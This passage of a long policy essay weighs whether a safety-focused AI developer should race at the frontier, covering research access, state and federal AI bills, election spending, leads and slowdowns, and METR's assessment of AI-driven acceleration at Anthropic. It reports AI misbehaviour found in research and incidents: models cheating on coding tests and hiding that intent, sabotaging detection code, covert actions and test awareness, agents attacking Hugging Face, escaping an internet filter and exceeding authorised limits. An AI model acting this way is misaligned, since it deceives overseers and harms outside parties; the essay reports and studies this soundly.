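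His other complaint is that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and if he is right, rivals that adopted Anthropic's practices would become much safer. But Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which supports the complaint. Copying Anthropic could still prevent a good deal of misuse of today's models and expose problems earlier. Yet even if rivals copied it perfectly, no company would have a plan for superintelligence, and they would all have less time to find one if competition had sped up development.

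## Access to frontier models and influence on policy

Safety-focused developers say that much of the research needed to produce a plan for aligning superintelligence depends on access to frontier models, and that governments listen to the companies that build these models. These two claims make up the rest of premise 3, and both could be true even if rivals copied nothing.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted

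In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive people, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

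Some dangers can be studied only in capable models. Models that could barely finish a task lasting a few minutes were too weak for researchers to learn how a swarm of agents comes to attack outside targets. But researchers did learn a good deal from weak models. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which described a way to break down the activity inside a tiny language model into features that people can interpret. Within eight months Anthropic had applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

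In December 2023 Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, published *AI Control*, a paper about getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The researchers had GPT-4 write code, sometimes with deliberately hidden flaws, and tested ways for the weaker GPT-3.5 and a few human reviewers to catch the flaws.

A pause in 2023 would also have delayed every later model, so researchers would still have had time to study the strong ones when they arrived. Amodei's argument is stronger if a slowdown can happen only once, perhaps because political will runs out or foreign rivals catch up. If a year of research cuts the risk by 2 per cent while models are weak and by 10 per cent once they are strong, the later slowdown is worth five times as much. But a guaranteed slowdown in 2023 would still have been the better choice if the later one had less than a one-in-five chance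 of happening. Slowing down has probably become harder since 2023, because there are more companies and far more money in the race, and AI now speeds up work on newer models.

A pause could also have given lawmakers time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worries that AI can go from a toy to "a country of geniuses" in the years Congress takes to act. But he also argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. If he is right, a pause would have helped Congress only if researchers had used it to learn more about those dangers.

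### Research inside and outside the companies

Some recent safety research could only have been done inside a frontier company. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, which reported that one of the company's reasoning models, during training, often planned in its written reasoning to cheat on coding tests. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because they could not read the model's unedited reasoning or change its training.

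In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic and Redwood published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Because the tasks came from real training, the experiment suggests that a company could produce such a model by accident.

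Outsiders had found a closely related effect nine months earlier, at much lower cost. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using a service that OpenAI sold to customers. The model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Another group reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

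Outsiders can also train their own models when small ones are enough. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. These models performed about as well on other subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data, and they resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material.

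These cases only partly support the claim about access. Outsiders can use public services and small models to discover a problem or try out a method, but they usually need a company's help to learn whether it matters in training a frontier model.

Researchers inside the companies also don't necessarily study the most neglected problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine per cent were about improving the human feedback used in training, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Another 24 per cent were about interpretability, which, according to the study, did not require the largest models.

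Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted models, the subject of Redwood's work, and none specifically on the safety of several AI systems interacting. Two years later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. The researchers could count only published papers, so they may have missed relevant work. They also expected companies to have little incentive to build models that misbehave by design for use in testing safety methods. Anthropic has since done a good deal of that research, so a company's priorities can change.

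### Access by agreement

Researchers can study a frontier model without working for the company that built it. In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly against their users' wishes, and Apollo Research helped to design and test the training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Apollo could read the models' reasoning, which showed that they had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models knew they were being tested.

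Ordinary customer access would not have been enough for that. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had roughly the access of a paying customer, failed.

By 2026 METR was working with more sensitive material, including the records of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. Agreements with companies can therefore provide much of the access that safety research needs. But each company decides what to share and can change its mind, and even the embedded evaluators have less access than employees. Outsiders also rarely have the computing power to repeat a large training run with one thing changed.

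A safety-focused developer is useful to research if it runs experiments that other companies would neither run nor allow, and it does not have to lead the field to do so. Amodei describes current models in general as a gold mine, and a model a few months behind the best would contain most of the same insights. If a law required every frontier company to admit researchers, as Amodei now proposes for safety evaluators, there would be even less need for a careful company to build its own models.

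### A seat at the table

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a large part of Anthropic's strategy for years has been the claim that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, where it could argue for rules that match the danger.

A frontier company can give officials evidence they would not otherwise have. According to Amodei, Claude Mythos Preview exposed serious risks to cybersecurity, which proved beyond doubt that AI models have national strategic consequences. He also saw policymakers becoming more open to action. The drawback is that the company produces this evidence by building something dangerous.

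It is less clear that a company must have the leading models for policymakers to listen to it. Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when Anthropic's models trailed OpenAI's. The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were professors who ran no AI company. Having leading models also did not protect Anthropic from government restrictions in 2026. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

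### California and New York

The first major test was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, which reached its final form in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and undergo yearly audits. An earlier version would also have let the state's attorney general sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred.

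In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, if legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and removed the state's power to sue developers before a catastrophe occurred. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible afterward and judge them partly on the quality of their safety plans. Legislators accepted many of its requests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed it in September.

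Critics say Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. Anthropic could answer that its changes made the bill more likely to become law, though they did not prevent the veto. In June 2026 Amodei asked for a government power to block a model before it causes harm, which resembles the early enforcement Anthropic had opposed. He says the risks have since become clear enough to write rules for. That position is consistent, but if Anthropic had supported the stronger version and the state had passed it, California would have had part of such an enforcement system two years earlier.

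SB 53, Wiener's next bill, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. Anthropic's support may have made it harder for the industry to claim that the bill was unworkable. But SB 53 also drew on a report by academics and other experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, and it asked much less of companies than SB 1047.

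Publishing a framework also restrains a company only modestly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real".

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised the bill's breadth and its fines at the time, but said the company had taken no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it. Amodei now lists RAISE with SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, as laws that Anthropic helped to pass, which is a fair account of the company's role in California's law but overstates its role in New York's.

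### Federal preemption and Anthropic's draft bill

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. Later that year Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without passing federal safety rules in their place. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed this in The New York Times, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Such a lopsided vote suggests that Anthropic's opposition was not decisive.

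Later proposals combined limits on state AI laws with outside checks on companies. In June 2026 members of both parties put forward the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the main companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also override state laws on frontier AI but require companies to use qualified outside evaluators.

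Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and six weeks later Amodei published his principles for legislation. The table compares the draft bill with the principles. Some details of the principles come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

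| | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Government agencies or evaluators they have approved, plus embedded evaluators |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
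| Who can stop it | A federal court, if the Commerce Department makes the case | The responsible authority, under clear procedures |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Free to be stricter in most areas |

Safety advocates strongly objected to the draft. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called himself "viscerally angry". Calvin thought the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He also noted that a judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it in use. Hashim added that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators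 or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. He thought this was indefensible for a company whose co-founder expected full recursive self-improvement as early as 2027.

The draft had some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI at first called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, according to The Straits Times, although he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, since the administration had twice acted against it that year. A rule that lets officials halt a model for safety could also let them punish a company they dislike. But the draft could have prevented such abuse by allowing quick appeals instead of making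 the Commerce Department prove imminent harm first.

After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November principles are much closer to what the critics wanted. He says a federal law should set a minimum and companies should stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. The improvement came after outsiders saw and attacked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in private, which weakens the case for relying on a company's private access to lawmakers.

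### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would write the laws. Anthropic helps fund Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in support of lighter federal rules. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes AI political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. However, later reports name OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the donor, rather than the company itself.

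Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. He withdrew another $25 million he had planned to give Leading the Future's network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The two groups fought hardest over Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost his primary in June. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won in November, including Wiener, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Their success rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

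Anthropic could not have spent this much without the revenue and investment its models brought in, so commercial success does give a safety-focused developer political power. But commercial success also makes leaders of rival companies rich, and some of them spend against regulation. If competition from Anthropic helped the industry grow, it also helped fund their spending against regulation.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

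Some of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the companies. In July, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei linked to it and used its phrase in the title of his essay. The 2023 pause letter had many more signatories, but most were outside the leading companies, and no laboratory did what it asked. Employees may have had more influence because their companies depend on them, though the incidents that summer also changed people's minds. This is a better argument for a researcher joining a frontier company than for founding another one, since employees of any such company have the same leverage.

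Amodei's essay proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic could take on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. Amodei later added that the United States should keep its controls on exporting advanced chips to China while it seeks cooperation.

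On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

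The outside auditors resemble Amodei's first step, and the regular meetings could develop into part of his second. But the accord does not limit the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The administration accepted the parts of the companies' proposals that required the least of the companies and the government. OpenAI, Meta and xAI signed too, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced the result.

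### The five principles

In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier:

1. They would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders it had approved, would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop the training, use or release of one that posed unacceptable risks.
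3. They would have to host embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.
5. Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if they did not.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. How much a wait slows progress depends on how long companies now take to put a new model to work on its successor, and on how much that model speeds up the research. If each generation takes six months and the wait adds three more, progress slows by a third. If researchers can do most of their other work during the wait, progress slows by much less. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed periods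 are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so regulators who judge models one by one may end up approving dangerous work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, which no frontier company has asked for.

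OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people, and for evidence of sufficient safeguards before progress continues past each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But it does not ask for a law or say who would enforce the limits. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman had said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Anthropic now asks for much stronger public control than OpenAI does.

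### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should not be the one to set the pace of frontier AI development. Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he thinks Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei's worries come second to his commercial ambitions, since they did not stop the company from preparing to sell shares. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered it. Banks tolerate supervisors because the law requires supervision and violations can bring severe fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that legal force behind them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

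Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block models, and in November he wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Karpf's point about advantage is stronger. Anthropic already does much of what the principles require, so the rules would burden its less careful rivals more. A universal waiting period would also tend to preserve the companies' current order, which benefits whoever is ahead.

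A rule can suit Anthropic and still be a good one, because a company that has already paid for safeguards will want others to pay too. The principles also include provisions that could hurt Anthropic, such as continued liability and an official power to stop its training runs. The better reason for suspicion is the gap between what Anthropic says publicly and what it has worked for. It helped pass laws requiring disclosure, asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, and circulated a federal bill with a much narrower power to stop models than its chief executive had called for in June.

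Bullock had been fairly kind about the leaked draft in October but was harsher by the end of November. He called Amodei's second essay very good but said that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which did not do what the essay describes. He believes the company's lobbying is consistent with wanting to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. Its support for SB 53 and its spending on candidates such as Wiener and Bores suggest otherwise, though disclosure laws like SB 53 still leave a company free to race.

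Bullock proposed a test in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. He predicted that the company would oppose such a bill, but said he would be glad to be wrong. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and appear more willing to regulate AI, but may still face resistance from the White House.

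## Gaining a lead in order to spend it on safety

Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei describes, a developer that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage, and it stays at the frontier only if it was already far enough ahead. Premise 4 is that a developer can gain such a lead and use it for safety work. The plan is to get ahead while AI is still fairly harmless, slow down once the models become dangerous, and use the time to study and secure them before anyone else has models as strong.

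A company has a three-month lead if its nearest competitor will need three months to reach the level the company is at today. Test scores give a rough estimate of this lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one number called the Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a company that is three and a half points ahead has a three-month lead. If progress became twice as fast, the same gap would be a lead of only six weeks.

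### A company's lead and a country's lead

In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were usually a few months apart at most, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders can hardly check the gap between the American companies because they can compare only released models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Its lead may therefore have been longer than its released models indicated, but its rivals may have had unreleased models too.

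The American lead over China seems to have changed little. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. If that estimate and his latest one are both right, nearly two years of racing among American companies did not widen the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is longer than Amodei implies, especially if the worry is that China would advance the frontier by itself. That distinction is reasonable, because a follower that copies known methods may trail by eight months and still need much longer to make the next advance alone.

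Anthropic cannot use the American lead over China on its own. If it slows down alone, OpenAI and Google will pass it long before a Chinese company does. The American companies can use that lead for safety only if they slow down together, either by agreement or because a law requires it.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but by his figures no company has a lead that long, and even the whole American lead over China would provide a year at most. His plan therefore needs other companies, and eventually China, to slow down too.

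### How much time a lead buys

If a company with a two-month lead stops work while its rivals continue at their usual speed, the rivals catch up in two months. If the company instead works at half their speed, it stays ahead for four months but still gives up two months of progress. In general, a company with a lead of *L* months that slows to a fraction *f* of its rivals' pace stays ahead for *L*/(1 − *f*) months and has given up *L* months of progress by the time they catch up.

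A longer lead would help, but racing to get one brings the dangerous stage nearer. Suppose the leader is on course to build dangerous models in 24 months and its rival in 26. The leader could build them in 20 months by racing, but the rival would probably speed up too, because it would have a stronger competitor to chase and more of the leader's work to learn from.

| What happens | Leader reaches the dangerous stage | Rival reaches it | Lead to spend |
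|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months |
| Leader races and rival gains two months | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months |
| Leader races and rival gains four months | Month 20 | Month 22 | 2 months |

If the leader always uses its whole lead for safety work, nobody goes beyond the dangerous stage until the rival reaches it. In the middle case, racing doubles the lead but brings the rival's arrival forward from month 26 to month 24. The world gets two more months to study dangerous models but four fewer to study the weaker ones that come before. In the last case, it also gets four fewer months to study the weaker models, but no extra time to study the dangerous ones.

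Racing can still be worthwhile in the middle case if research on stronger models is much more productive. Suppose again that a year of research cuts the risk by 2 per cent while models are weak and by 10 per cent once they are strong. Racing then gives up about 0.7 percentage points of risk reduction and gains about 1.7, but only if the leader slows down once models are strong. If the chance of that is less than 40 per cent, racing does more harm than good even in the middle case.

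Rivals may also respond to the slowdown. A company that expects the leader to stop at a known point can tell its investors exactly how much progress it needs to catch up, so it may spend more on trying. But in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, a delay that rivals can see and believe might persuade them to slow down too. The leader has to guess which reaction it will get, and once it has used up its lead, it can only regain it by racing again.

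A developer can lose a lead of several months in a day if someone steals its model's weights, so the plan to spend that lead on safety works only if the weights are secure.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed

The plan also requires a company to recognise when the dangerous stage has begun. Amodei's candidate for that stage is recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that this and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him to call for a slowdown. METR spent part of the autumn measuring how far recursive self-improvement had gone at Anthropic.

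The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for this, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

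METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which showed the company's scores growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also wrote that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

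The figure depends a good deal on METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

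METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been working at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more data.

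Employees who used the best internal model thought the effect on their own work was far larger, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR found such answers hard to interpret. People can write code 12 times as fast and still have to wait for an experiment to finish, so a huge gain on individual tasks is compatible with a doubling overall.

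Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason, because publishing the methods could speed up the whole field. But it also means that a company protecting its lead withholds evidence the public could use to judge whether it is time to spend that lead on safety.

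Anthropic itself had found the moment hard to identify. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company published in August with the private version METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

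In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company could therefore cross its own threshold months before it agrees that it has, even if everyone is honest, and each month of delay would leave it less of the time it meant to spend on safety.

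The finding also means that Anthropic would lose more progress by pausing. If it now makes two years of progress in one, stopping all its research for six weeks would lose it as much progress as it used to make in twelve. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show whether the company's lead is growing or whether OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay and waiting period

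Anthropic first disclosed its delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches found it among the risk factors, where the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft. (Pretraining produces a base model, which a company can train further to make several finished models.) Five weeks later Amodei announced the delay to the public, saying it would be at least six weeks and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

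According to Amodei, no incident forced the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Business Today reports that staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, and that they also set up restricted computing environments for the most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with their own.

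Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was in staff. It had moved dozens of people from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over a hundred more. The financial cost is harder to see. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, though it suggests they were not very worried by it.

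Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify the new one. The objection is fair, but Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded staff could in principle confirm when pretraining starts.

The delay probably held up dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and got a median of two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, including work on making training more efficient, and the company could apply the results once pretraining began. Lifland's estimate depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, so the exact figure deserves little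 confidence. Still, postponing one training run does not slow a company's progress by the same amount, so the delay looks easier to justify as security work than as a slowdown.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period targets self-improvement more directly. It applies to each new model that advances the frontier, but work on alignment and security is exempt. Lifland estimated what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them the whole time AI was taking over AI research.

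| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he called generous.

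The Straits Times saw the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law as a sign of commercial pressure. The gap also follows from how short a lead can be. A company two or three months ahead that waited 60 to 90 days on its own might use up its whole lead on one model, whereas nobody would lose their place under a rule that binds everyone. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow. The exemption for safety work weakens the rule at any length, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts. A better tool for finding errors in training data, for instance, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

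Google kept releasing models in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, when Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google must have planned most of the releases earlier, so they don't prove that it sped up because Anthropic had slowed down. But Anthropic's example had no visible effect on them.

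### OpenAI's pauses

An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 forced the company to pause some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after that date.

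On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

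OpenAI therefore lost several weeks of training and a flagship release, while its competitors continued developing models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for part of August, after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. But it finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. It also released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September.

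OpenAI paused because it could not contain its models, not to carry out the plan in premise 4, and it would have had strong reasons to pause whether it was first or third. Its pauses do help show how far a delay sets a company back. In late November its best model was still close to Anthropic's, so a frontier company can apparently lose some weeks of training without dropping out of the race. This makes fear of being overtaken a weaker excuse for refusing a short delay than the companies' warnings about close competition suggest.

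### Racing authoritarian states

Amodei rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about keeping a lead, and it has the most influence in Washington.

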